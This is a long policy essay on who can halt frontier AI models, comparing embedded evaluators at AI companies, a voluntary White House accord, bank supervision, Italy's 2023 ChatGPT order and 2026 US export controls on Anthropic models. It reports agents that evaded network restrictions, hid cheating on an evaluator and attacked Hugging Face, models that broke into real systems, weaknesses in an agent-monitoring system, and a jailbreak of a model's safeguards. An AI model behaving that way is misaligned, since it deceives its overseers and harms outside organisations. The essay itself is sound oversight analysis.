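On 30 November 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. It postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage, from November to January so it could improve security and alignment (making a model act as people intend). Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story published by WSOC-TV. He said Anthropic would extend the delay if safety hadn't improved enough by January.

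Amodei called the delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors didn't seem to mind the delay, and Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, although other news may have contributed.

A voluntary delay can do as much good as one that a regulator orders, for as long as it lasts. Anthropic's delay also came before training, which is earlier in development than OpenAI's committee is known to have acted. But if a rival released a much better model in December, Anthropic could start training the next day, whereas under a stop order it would need someone else's permission. Anthropic will also decide for itself whether it has made enough progress to resume.

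Amodei, who announced the delay, holds shares in Anthropic, including some options, that were worth about $26 billion at that day's closing price, though the company's founders have promised to give 80 percent of their wealth to charity. The delay could easily have cost him money, so his stake doesn't make it insincere. But the public is still relying on his judgement and that of his colleagues, and he seems to accept that this isn't enough. In the same essay he asked for mandatory testing by the government or by organisations it licenses, and for blocks on training or releasing models when safety hasn't kept up with their abilities.

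### The case for checks inside the company

A company can give an internal body information it wouldn't want to publish, such as test results that would help hackers or rivals. The members can start work before a model is finished and act on what they learn within days, without waiting for a lawsuit or a new law. They can lift a mistaken delay just as quickly. They may also understand the technology better than a judge. Kolter's testimony supports this argument, since his committee delayed releases several times just by asking for more data.

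Critics reply that these advantages depend on someone inside the company recognising a problem and reporting it. At Boeing, the FAA's representatives had the information and expertise to question MCAS, but their doubts never reached the agency. OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble weeks before the company disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, but a committee of part-time directors could have acted only if someone had told it about those signs.

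The companies' stronger argument is about speed. An outside regulator would have trouble acting as quickly as their own oversight bodies, and a six-week delay can matter a great deal when models improve this fast. Their argument about information is weaker, because they could give an outside regulator the same access under confidentiality rules. The companies could also improve their own oversight bodies with small changes. OpenAI's committee could have its own staff and publish a short account of each delay after the model is released. Anthropic could let its trustees temporarily hold back a release while they consult the board.

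Outside evaluators now work inside the companies, with access much like an employee's. The board and the trust would also depend less on executives if these evaluators reported urgent concerns to them directly.

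## Bank supervisors and the evaluators placed inside AI companies

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. None of these evaluators can stop a training run or block a release. Anthropic compares them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks, but those examiners work for an agency that can order a bank to change its behaviour and, in the worst case, close it.

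Outsiders used to get much less, as OpenAI's answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) show. OpenAI gave several outside groups early versions of its o3 model to test. It then reported their findings in its own documents "where possible and relevant", so readers saw only what it chose to include.

### METR's team at Anthropic

METR is a nonprofit that studies what frontier models can do and how they might go wrong. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff now have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Anthropic fears the architecture could leak, because evaluators may also work for other companies. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants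 s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic generally tries to share such details when the stakes justify it, after an internal check.

Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. This openness could matter as much as access to documents, because employees may have doubts that go unreported, as happened with MCAS at Boeing.

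METR can publish its conclusions about risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance. If METR thinks a redaction went too far, it can say so publicly, and readers would then at least know that something important was missing.

Under the rules in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. That might still allow a modest fee, but METR has plenty of other money, having raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. A bigger weakness is that Anthropic chose METR and can presumably end the arrangement.

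Anthropic is setting up three levels of access for its evaluators, and only METR is at the top one. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. They include SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing what Anthropic wrote about chemical and biological weapons in its August risk report. Caution about publishing on that subject is reasonable because the details could help someone build a weapon, but Anthropic could also refuse permission to publish a finding that was merely embarrassing.

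### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman promised in September that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators.

Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. Transluce will assess OpenAI's own safety tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi compared Goodfire's role to contract work.

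These projects are worthwhile but narrow. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was smaller than METR had proposed. thezvi pointed out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies. Bank examiners spend much of their time on that kind of question.

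OpenAI also has considerable control over Apollo's conversations with OpenAI staff. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive discussion. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

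In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, says that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies there that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed called the terms a retreat from Altman's promise. They have an obvious grievance, but they had worked closely with outside investigators and knew what access those investigators needed.

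Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce staff will have six weeks of access from early December, including to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, the models' raw reasoning, and a large number of records from earlier tests. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. OpenAI approves the individual staff, can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and decides whether to grant more access. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

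The agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models. This restriction is serious because the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July did so during OpenAI's internal testing. If Transluce found similar behaviour in an internal-only model, it couldn't tell the public.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, will receive Transluce's unredacted report. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions directly to the committee. This connects an outside evaluator to an existing veto, which may be more useful than a public report with gaps. But Transluce describes the direct route as one for disagreements about its working conditions, so it isn't clear whether Transluce could also use it to give an urgent warning about a model.

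The terms are better than they were in the summer. In a pilot that began in July, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected the safeguards it was using, but they hadn't checked the fixes.

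### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to set up controls on its frontier models, a team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls independently, and a board committee to receive the reports and ensure the company fixes any problems. The accord is voluntary. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the president called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

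CNA (2026) reported that on 3 December the White House announced dates for some of these steps. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by then.

The government won't appoint the auditors or tell them how to test. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the companies will meet regularly to set standards themselves. Each company can therefore choose its auditor, pay it and help write the standard it applies. The accord doesn't provide for the pooled pay or random assignment that made Gujarat's pollution auditors more accurate, and it gives auditors no right to publish their findings or halt anything. Its main benefit may be that auditors can report problems to a company's directors, even if the executives would rather not hear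 about them.

### What a bank examiner can do

Bank supervisors can take increasingly severe measures. In the United States, examiners start by asking questions and requesting documents. If they find a weakness, they can issue a formal finding that the bank has to address, and they mark serious ones for immediate attention. If the bank still doesn't fix the problem, the regulator can negotiate a written agreement, issue an order or impose fines. It can also limit dividends, stop the bank from growing or remove its executives. As a last resort, regulators can withdraw the bank's deposit insurance or licence.

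Most problems never reach the stage where supervisors use their strongest powers, because a bank that receives a first letter knows what could follow if it doesn't answer. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue that Anthropic's plan places evaluators inside the company, as supervisors are placed inside banks, but leaves out what makes bank supervision work: independent pay, a series of escalating measures, and the power to impose the most severe ones.

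The claim that a bank doesn't pay its supervisor is a little too generous to banking. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises American national banks, gets nearly all its money by charging those banks, and the Swiss regulator, FINMA, also charges the institutions it supervises. The important protection is that the charges are compulsory.

A bank can sometimes change regulators, though. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved from the Comptroller to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency and also relied on fees. Congress abolished that office after the financial crisis. An AI company can change evaluators much more easily, since it doesn't need permission.

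| | Who pays | What they can publish | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR must not depend on Anthropic's money | Its conclusions, with narrow redactions | Nothing |
| Transluce at OpenAI | No fee, but OpenAI covers computing costs | A report on released models, with redactions | Nothing |
| Auditors under the accord | The company that hires them | No guaranteed right to publish | Nothing |
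| US bank examiners | Compulsory charges on banks, or the regulator's own income | Very little | Their agency can restrict or close the bank |

METR has one clear advantage over bank examiners, which is that it can take its case to the public. Examiners generally have to keep their findings secret, so if they lose an argument with a bank or with their own superiors, depositors won't hear about it.

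METR's team also has only six people. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that the comparison with banks works against Anthropic, since large banks get whole teams of examiners. He sells security services, so he may be inclined to favour more checking. But his point is hard to dismiss, because six people with an employee's access will have more documents than they can read and will have to choose which to skip.

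### Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, a day after customers withdrew $42 billion. It had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. In its review that April, the Federal Reserve admitted that its supervisors had noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed interest rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but hadn't issued a formal finding about it until November 2022. They planned to lower the bank's rating for this risk, but the bank failed before they had done so. By then it had 31 unresolved findings in total, about three times as many as similar banks.

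The supervisors had the access and powers that AI evaluators lack, and they were still too slow. Staff told the reviewers that a change in Fed policy had pressured them to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before reaching a conclusion. The amount of proof a veto body needs can therefore matter as much as its formal powers. If outsiders could stop an AI model only after proving it was dangerous, they would probably spend months building a case too.

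FINMA was more active at Credit Suisse, which the Swiss authorities pushed into a takeover by UBS in March 2023. That December, FINMA reported that it had carried out 108 on-site reviews of the bank from 2018 to 2022. The reviews found 382 points that needed action, 113 of which it rated as high or critical risks. It also opened repeated enforcement proceedings. The bank's managers never fixed the underlying problems, and FINMA asked for stronger powers, including the power to impose fines, which it didn't have.

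Rosenbacke and colleagues take Credit Suisse as a reminder that a supervisor must use its powers, since FINMA never used its strongest one, withdrawing the bank's licence. That seems a little unfair, because withdrawing the licence of a bank that size would have caused the kind of crisis FINMA wanted to prevent. The more useful lesson is that a veto body needs intermediate powers it can use without causing a crisis, like the FAA's limit on how many aircraft Boeing could build. For an AI company, such a power might be a two-week pause on one training run.

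Examiners who work inside a bank can also become too deferential. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out what had gone wrong in its supervision before the financial crisis. Based on interviews with its staff, he concluded that supervisors deferred too much to banks and were reluctant to contradict their own bosses. But he interviewed them after the crisis, when people are likely to see more deference than they noticed at the time.

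Better measurements come from *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), in which Sumit Agarwal and three other economists studied American banks that federal and state supervisors took turns examining. The federal supervisors lowered ratings almost twice as often. The study found no sign that state supervisors were hoping for jobs at the banks. They seemed to give more weight to the local economy, and to some extent they had fewer resources. The study shows that two honest supervisors with the same access can reach different decisions if they answer to different people. It doesn't show that being based inside a bank makes supervisors lenient, because the ones it covered weren't necessarily resident examiners.

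Evaluators inside AI companies may have an even stronger reason than bank supervisors to be polite. They need employees to volunteer information, many know people at the companies, and some will want to work there. OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods, but these can't completely separate evaluators from companies in a small field that needs rare skills.

### The supervisor in *Who Can Say No?*

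Rosenbacke and colleagues want to turn these evaluators into supervisors with a limited veto. Each company would first publish who can stop a model, who can overrule that person, and whether anyone has ever used or tested the power. A contract would then give an outsider the power to stop certain actions, and a law would eventually make the arrangement permanent.

The outsiders would form a team inside each company, and a pooled fund would pay them. If they had a concern, they would raise it with a named senior person, then with the board, and finally with an independent body, with a time limit at each step. At the end of this path, someone who doesn't report to the chief executive could block three kinds of action:

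- starting a training run above a set amount of computing
- releasing a model above a set level of ability
- letting AI agents operate outside a sandbox (a sealed test environment)

A short list is sensible because the company would know in advance what it was agreeing to and the supervisor couldn't interfere with every product decision. Contracts would also have to specify what evidence a stop requires, how long it can last and how the company can appeal. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a brief emergency stop that only the independent body could extend. They also suggest recording and reviewing the supervisor's decisions not to act, which might have helped at Silicon Valley Bank.

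The independent body is the weakest part of the plan. In the main text, it manages the pooled fund, defines what counts as a complete review and decides whether to extend an emergency stop. But the appendix outlines a body of five to seven people that isn't a regulator, doesn't evaluate models and has no power to stop anything. It would only read companies' answers about who is in control and publish a judgement of them. Such a body would be badly placed to decide whether a training run should continue.

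The outline also limits each contributor to 20 percent of the body's funding, so the body would need at least five contributors. AI companies and large investors would share the cost. This would protect the body from any one company, but investors who own shares in the AI companies could lose money from a stop too.

A stop also puts the first company to accept it at a disadvantage, so Rosenbacke and colleagues would delay the stops on training and release until a set number of companies had signed. They don't attach this condition to the third stop, on agents leaving the sandbox. A company could adopt that one alone and lose fairly little, and it is the stop most relevant to the attack on Hugging Face.

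The paper acknowledges many unsolved problems. A company facing an expensive stop could withdraw from the contract, restructure or move the work to another country. Publishing who holds each power shows outsiders whom to pressure. Large companies can absorb the cost of oversight more easily than small ones. If named individuals have too much to lose, they may choose whatever is easiest to defend. The supervisor would still rely on the company for information and expertise, and somebody would have to watch the supervisor. The proposal also assumes that people can shut the system down, a technical problem the paper leaves to others.

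There is little evidence for the plan. An appendix lists fifty older examples of veto power, from football referees to Roman tribunes, but a note there presents them only as illustrations, not as evidence that the methods would work for AI. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend. They received no funding for the paper, and their work on these tools doesn't make the proposal wrong, but they could benefit if companies adopted it.

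### What OpenAI's engineers saw in May

The power to stop something is useful only if its holder knows when to use it. In May 2026, OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised communication and internet traffic of the agents that later attacked Hugging Face, but they didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Before then, agents got around network restrictions and tried to hide that they had cheated an evaluator. Rosenbacke and colleagues take this account from a scientific panel set up by the United Nations.

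If METR had held a veto over these tests, in May it would have had evidence of some odd traffic but no known victim. OpenAI's own engineers, who had full access, didn't see the danger, so a visiting evaluator might well have missed it too. If the contract had required strong evidence to stop the tests, METR would probably have waited until July like everyone else.

One solution is to make the trigger so simple that nobody has to understand the problem first. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall by an amount fixed beforehand, whatever the cause. An AI company could pause a test whenever agents made an unauthorised connection to the internet, and resume it only when someone had explained the connection. This would produce false alarms. If there were 20 a year and each pause lasted two days, the company would lose up to 40 days of testing, perhaps to catch one real attack. It might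 accept that loss after July, but it probably wouldn't have before.

Someone also has to examine the evidence. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 existing records of its own tests and found three cases, later four, in which its models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Outsiders would also struggle to review that many records. Mother Jones reported that the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had only six days on site and left much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement they rated as significantly worse than human researchers'.

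Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to complete a review defined in advance. In an invented example, a company finishes a new model every 90 days and each review takes 120. With only one review team, the second model waits 30 days for its review to start, the third waits 60, and the fifth waits 120, by which time the company has finished the sixth.

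Hiring a second team would remove the queue, but each review would still end 30 days after the company had finished the next model. To fix that, the company would have to shorten the reviews or wait for them.

Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that there is no natural limit at which the gap becomes unsafe. A review's length does not determine its quality. They suggest that each company commit in advance to what a review must settle before the next step can begin, and they call unfinished work "review debt". Companies would have a strong incentive to define the review narrowly or start timing the building late, so the supervisor should time both the building and the review. Even imperfect numbers would be useful if they showed the gap growing from one model to the next.

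### Evaluators without a veto

A reasonable argument for leaving evaluators without a veto is that employees may speak more freely to someone who can't shut down their project. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies shared their most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. The companies approved which confidential facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. They might have shared much less if METR could have halted their work.

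Companies aren't always candid even with evaluators who lack a veto. OpenAI's assessors have no power to stop anything, and the company still restricts whom they can talk to. Bank examiners have a great deal of power, and they get their information because the law requires banks to provide it. No such law covers evaluators at AI companies, so for now they depend on the companies' goodwill, and asking for a veto could reduce it. A company that had to accept a veto might also invite a more compliant evaluator.

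A veto would also expose the evaluator to lawsuits. A mistaken six-week halt could easily cost a large AI company more than the $71 million that METR raised, and the company might sue to recover its losses. If an evaluator with a veto let a dangerous model through, the victims might sue too. Governments usually protect their regulators from most such claims. A private evaluator would need similar protection in its contract, or it might never dare to use its veto.

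Publishing an evaluation in itself puts some pressure on a company. In May 2026 METR (2026) published a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model, and METR objected to the sample size and the wording of the questions, among other things. A company that wants customers and governments to trust its risk reports can't easily ignore such criticism.

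The review also came out about three months after the report it criticised, and publication can take longer if the company gets time to respond. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's principles for assessors, which include time to fix problems before the findings are published. That delay makes sense for a security flaw that hackers could exploit, but much less sense for a finding that the company shouldn't release a model next week.

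Evaluators don't need a veto if they report to someone who has one, as Gujarat's pollution auditors do. OpenAI could require its Safety and Security Committee to answer urgent warnings from any of the four assessors within a few days. Anthropic hasn't announced a similar committee, so METR's quickest option there, apart from persuading the executives, is to publish its warnings.

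## Two government orders that took AI models offline

A government can sometimes stop an AI model within hours, which outside evaluators can't do. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic shut both down for everyone, and the public couldn't use Fable again for 18 days.

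Both governments acted before doing most of their investigating. The Italian authority published its reasons and its conditions for lifting the order. The Commerce Department gave no reasons, even to Anthropic, so it is still hard to say whether the department stopped something dangerous.

### ChatGPT in Italy

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets each national authority limit or ban the processing of personal data, either permanently or while it investigates. The law doesn't mention chatbots, but ChatGPT can't answer users without processing their data, so an authority can use this power to take it offline.

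Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, started looking into ChatGPT after news reports that a fault on 20 March 2023 had let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days after the fault, the Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, signed an order. The Garante's *Register of Measures No 112 of 30 March 2023* (2023) gives four main grounds: OpenAI didn't tell people how it used their data, it had no proper legal basis for training its models on that data, ChatGPT got facts about people wrong, and OpenAI didn't check users' ages although its terms set a minimum age of 13. The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and ignoring it could lead to a fine or prison.

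Stanzione acted alone under a rule for emergencies. His order would lapse unless the Garante's board ratified it at its next meeting, within 30 days. In an online discussion quoted by Benedetto (2023), the Italian lawyer Carlo Blengino complained that the order didn't explain what the emergency was. He had a point, because the problems it listed weren't new, as ChatGPT had been on the market for four months, and it left out a new one, the fault of 20 March.

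OpenAI blocked users in Italy and offered to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. OpenAI's managers met the regulator's board by video on 5 April, and the board ratified the order three days later. On 11 April the board set out how OpenAI could restore the service.

The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) lists nine conditions, seven of which OpenAI had to meet by 30 April. The company had to explain how it used people's data in training and let them object, even if they had never used ChatGPT. It had to correct false statements about people or, if that was technically impossible, erase their data. It could no longer cite its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and it had to ask users their age. For the other two conditions, OpenAI had until 15 May to run a publicity campaign and until 31 May to submit a plan for proper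 age checks.

OpenAI brought ChatGPT back on 28 April. In a statement published by The Decoder (2023), the Garante welcomed the company's "steps forward" and said it would keep investigating.

The order won many concessions from OpenAI within a month, but it left the hardest problems unresolved. The new age check relied on the age users entered. The Garante had not decided whether OpenAI could lawfully train on data about people who had never used ChatGPT. Blocking Italian users did not remove Italians' data from the model, which remained available elsewhere.

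### A fine that didn't last

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI 15 million euros and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. It found that OpenAI had trained its models without first identifying a legal basis, had failed to report the March 2023 data breach to the Garante, and had broken the rules on transparency and age checks. It also found that OpenAI had never run the publicity campaign required in 2023.

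That campaign was one of the two conditions due after ChatGPT's return. Once the service was back, the Garante could enforce the condition only by fining OpenAI or blocking ChatGPT again. A veto body that lifts a stop order in return for promises gives up most of its leverage, so it should require the most important changes before lifting the order.

OpenAI appealed. In March 2025 the Court of Rome suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provided a guarantee for the full amount, and a year later it annulled the whole decision. The judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), depended on which country's regulator was in charge. Under the GDPR, if a company has a main office in the EU and its activities affect several member states, the regulator in that office's country is mainly responsible for overseeing it. OpenAI had created an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the Italian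 order, and the Irish regulator recognised it as OpenAI's EU base on 15 February 2024.

The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date, and it had sent the continuing ones to Ireland. The judge disagreed. Guidance from the EU's data protection board says an unfinished case moves to the new lead authority, and the judge saw no basis for an exception. If jurisdiction depended on the type of violation, a court would also have to examine the violations before it knew whether the regulator could act.

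The court therefore never considered whether OpenAI had broken the law, as two legal scholars pointed out in a commentary reported by PPC Land. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) counts OpenAI's fine as the only one of its kind in Europe, so no such fine remains in force.

Under the court's reasoning, the Garante would have kept the case if it had finished before 15 February 2024. It had issued its order more than ten months before that date, but opened formal proceedings only on 26 January. The ruling weakened the emergency power less than the fine, since the judge noted that the GDPR still lets any national authority take urgent provisional measures, even when another country's authority is in charge.

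### What "complete independence" means

EU law requires data protection authorities to act with "complete independence". The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this strictly in a 2010 case against Germany, where regional governments supervised the authorities that oversaw private companies. The court ruled out any influence from the companies an authority supervises, and any instructions or other outside influence, "whether direct or indirect", according to EDRi's *ECJ*. Germany argued that its oversight only checked whether the authorities acted legally. But a government may have an interest in a case, so the authority can't be part of the government, as the EDPS (2010) explained.

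The Court of Justice of the European Union applied the test to dismissals in *Commission v Hungary* (2014). Hungary had appointed András Jóri as data protection supervisor for six years from September 2008, then abolished his office at the end of 2011 and gave the job to someone else. Hungary argued that it had only changed its model of supervision, and that reinstating Jóri would mean dismissing his successor early too.

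The Court of Justice of the European Union still ruled against Hungary. Its *Judgment in Case C-288/12* (2014) explains that a supervisor who could lose the job early might slip into "prior compliance" with politicians, doing what they wanted without being ordered to. A country may reorganise its authority, but it must let the supervisor finish the term unless the rules already in force allow a dismissal.

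This protection is much stronger than the US Supreme Court now allows for members of the Federal Trade Commission. It does less to limit party influence over appointments. Italy's parliament elects the Garante's board, and Fanpage.it's *Auto blu per incontrare Arianna Meloni e sconti sui voli* links three of the four members who handled the ChatGPT case to particular parties' shares of the seats.

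### The investigation of the Garante

On 15 January 2026 Italian finance police searched the Garante's headquarters. Prosecutors were investigating Stanzione and the other three board members for possible embezzlement and corruption, according to Reuters' *Italy's privacy watchdog, scourge of US big tech, hit by corruption probe* (2026). All four took part in the ChatGPT decision of April 2023, but the reported allegations concern their expenses and other companies, not OpenAI.

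One allegation is that the members received status cards worth 6,000 euros each from ITA Airways, which got only a formal sanction for privacy irregularities. Another concerns Meta's smart glasses, over which the Garante cut a draft fine of 44 million euros to 1 million and then annulled it because of its own delays. Prosecutors also allege that one member used an official car to visit a political party's offices.

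The board members deny wrongdoing, and ITA disputes the prosecutors' account of the cards. Il Foglio's *Indagine sul Garante della Privacy* (2026) stressed that the inquiry was at a preliminary stage and had established no criminal liability. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Privacy Guarantor* reported that one member, Guido Scorza, resigned anyway, saying the Garante needed credibility. In June the Court of Auditors was also looking into the board's expenses, according to Ottopagine's *Garante Privacy, la Corte dei conti indaga sulle spese del collegio* (2026).

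Coverage by *Report*, a programme on the public broadcaster Rai, prompted the investigation. In October 2025 the Garante had sanctioned Rai because the programme had aired a private conversation between the then culture minister and his wife. A court overturned that sanction in January 2026, according to Legance's *The Italian Data Protection Authority has mandatory time limits* (2026). This doesn't necessarily mean the sanction was political, but a regulator that can punish journalists for embarrassing a minister needs to be above suspicion.

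In Verfassungsblog's *Independence as Immunity* (2026), Pietro Paolo Gilardino argued that EU judges have protected these authorities from everyone else without protecting the public from them. He proposed a European ombudsman to investigate their finances and conflicts of interest, but not their privacy decisions. He also proposed regular outside reviews to catch "silent corruption", his term for a regulator letting a case expire instead of openly dropping it.

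Both ideas seem sensible, and neither would require a weaker test of independence. The test already rules out influence from supervised companies as well as from governments, so if the allegations about ITA are true, the Garante has failed it. Italy had no one responsible for noticing such a failure.

### A voluntary review, then an order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on reviewing frontier models before release. According to Mondaq, it gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme in which developers would let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. Earlier drafts had reportedly allowed 90 days. The head of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which ones the scheme covered. The order stated that it did not authorise any compulsory licence or approval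 for new models.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the following week. They shared an underlying model, but Fable, the public version, sent risky requests about hacking or biology to a weaker model. The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable* reports Anthropic's claim that an earlier version, Mythos Preview, had found severe flaws in "every major operating system and web browser". Anyone who got around Fable's safeguards might therefore gain a powerful tool for breaking into computers.

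Amazon's security researchers reportedly found a way to do that. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the order followed within about a day, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) says that other companies had also warned the government.

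Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. Bloomberg saw a copy, and The Straits Times published its account as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The letter required Anthropic, until further notice, to have a licence to give either model to any "foreign person", anywhere in the world. In it, Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and cited export laws on civilian technology that an enemy's military intelligence could use, but he did not explain why these two models needed the restriction.

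The order let Americans keep using both models, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* pointed out. But it covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff, and the company presumably had no quick way to check every user's nationality. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night.

### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic said it had received only spoken evidence from the government. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the technique as little more than asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. In a demonstration, this had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

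Anthropic also objected to the standard for recalling a model. Testers, including the US and British governments, had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a "universal jailbreak", a method that works on a wide range of forbidden requests. Narrower jailbreaks exist for every company's models. Anthropic argued that no developer could release a new model if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

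Anthropic had an obvious reason to call the flaw minor, and outsiders couldn't check this. A technique that finds small flaws in one program might find serious ones in another. But if other models could do the same, removing Fable gave very little protection, because hackers could use those instead.

Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, under a law with a transparent and fair process based on technical facts.

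### Lifting the controls

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick let the company give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", citing "significant progress" on the risks (Fortune, 2026). About 100 organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure regained access. Foreign employees at the approved organisations and at Anthropic could also use it, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

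The version with fewer limits on hacking returned first. That makes sense if the government was worried about who was using the model, since these organisations could use it to find their own weaknesses. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring public access to Fable the next day.

In a letter of 30 June, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick said a licence was "no longer required" for either model. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, according to the Financial Times report that Engadget cites, and to cooperate with the government, according to DW. It is hard to tell from these commitments what changed, because Anthropic said on the first night that it was already monitoring for attacks. Italy's conditions were much more specific, and anyone could check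 whether OpenAI's website met them.

Lutnick's only public comment, reported by CNA, was that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Zafar (2026) noted in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the department had never explained the controls. In late July the first letter still wasn't officially public, and it was unclear exactly what Amazon had found or whether anyone independent had confirmed it.

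### GPT-5.6 and the senators' letter

In the same month, OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave the model only to a small group of vetted partners. Sam Altman said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he didn't like "the government picking the customers".

His complaint also applies to the partial release of Mythos. The executive order let the government help choose the trusted partners in its voluntary scheme but set no criteria for choosing them. Early access to a leading model can be very valuable to a company, so officials who control that access can reward their friends without blocking anything.

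Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August, asking it to explain within 30 days how it decided to restrict advanced models. They argued that sudden, unexplained interruptions would push customers in America and abroad towards Chinese models. MeriTalk reported that the administration had finished its voluntary scheme on time but hadn't said what was in it or when companies would start using it. The senators wanted Congress to write a proper process into law, and members have since proposed several bills.

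### The orders side by side

| | Italy, 2023 | United States, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | GDPR power to limit data processing | Export control law |
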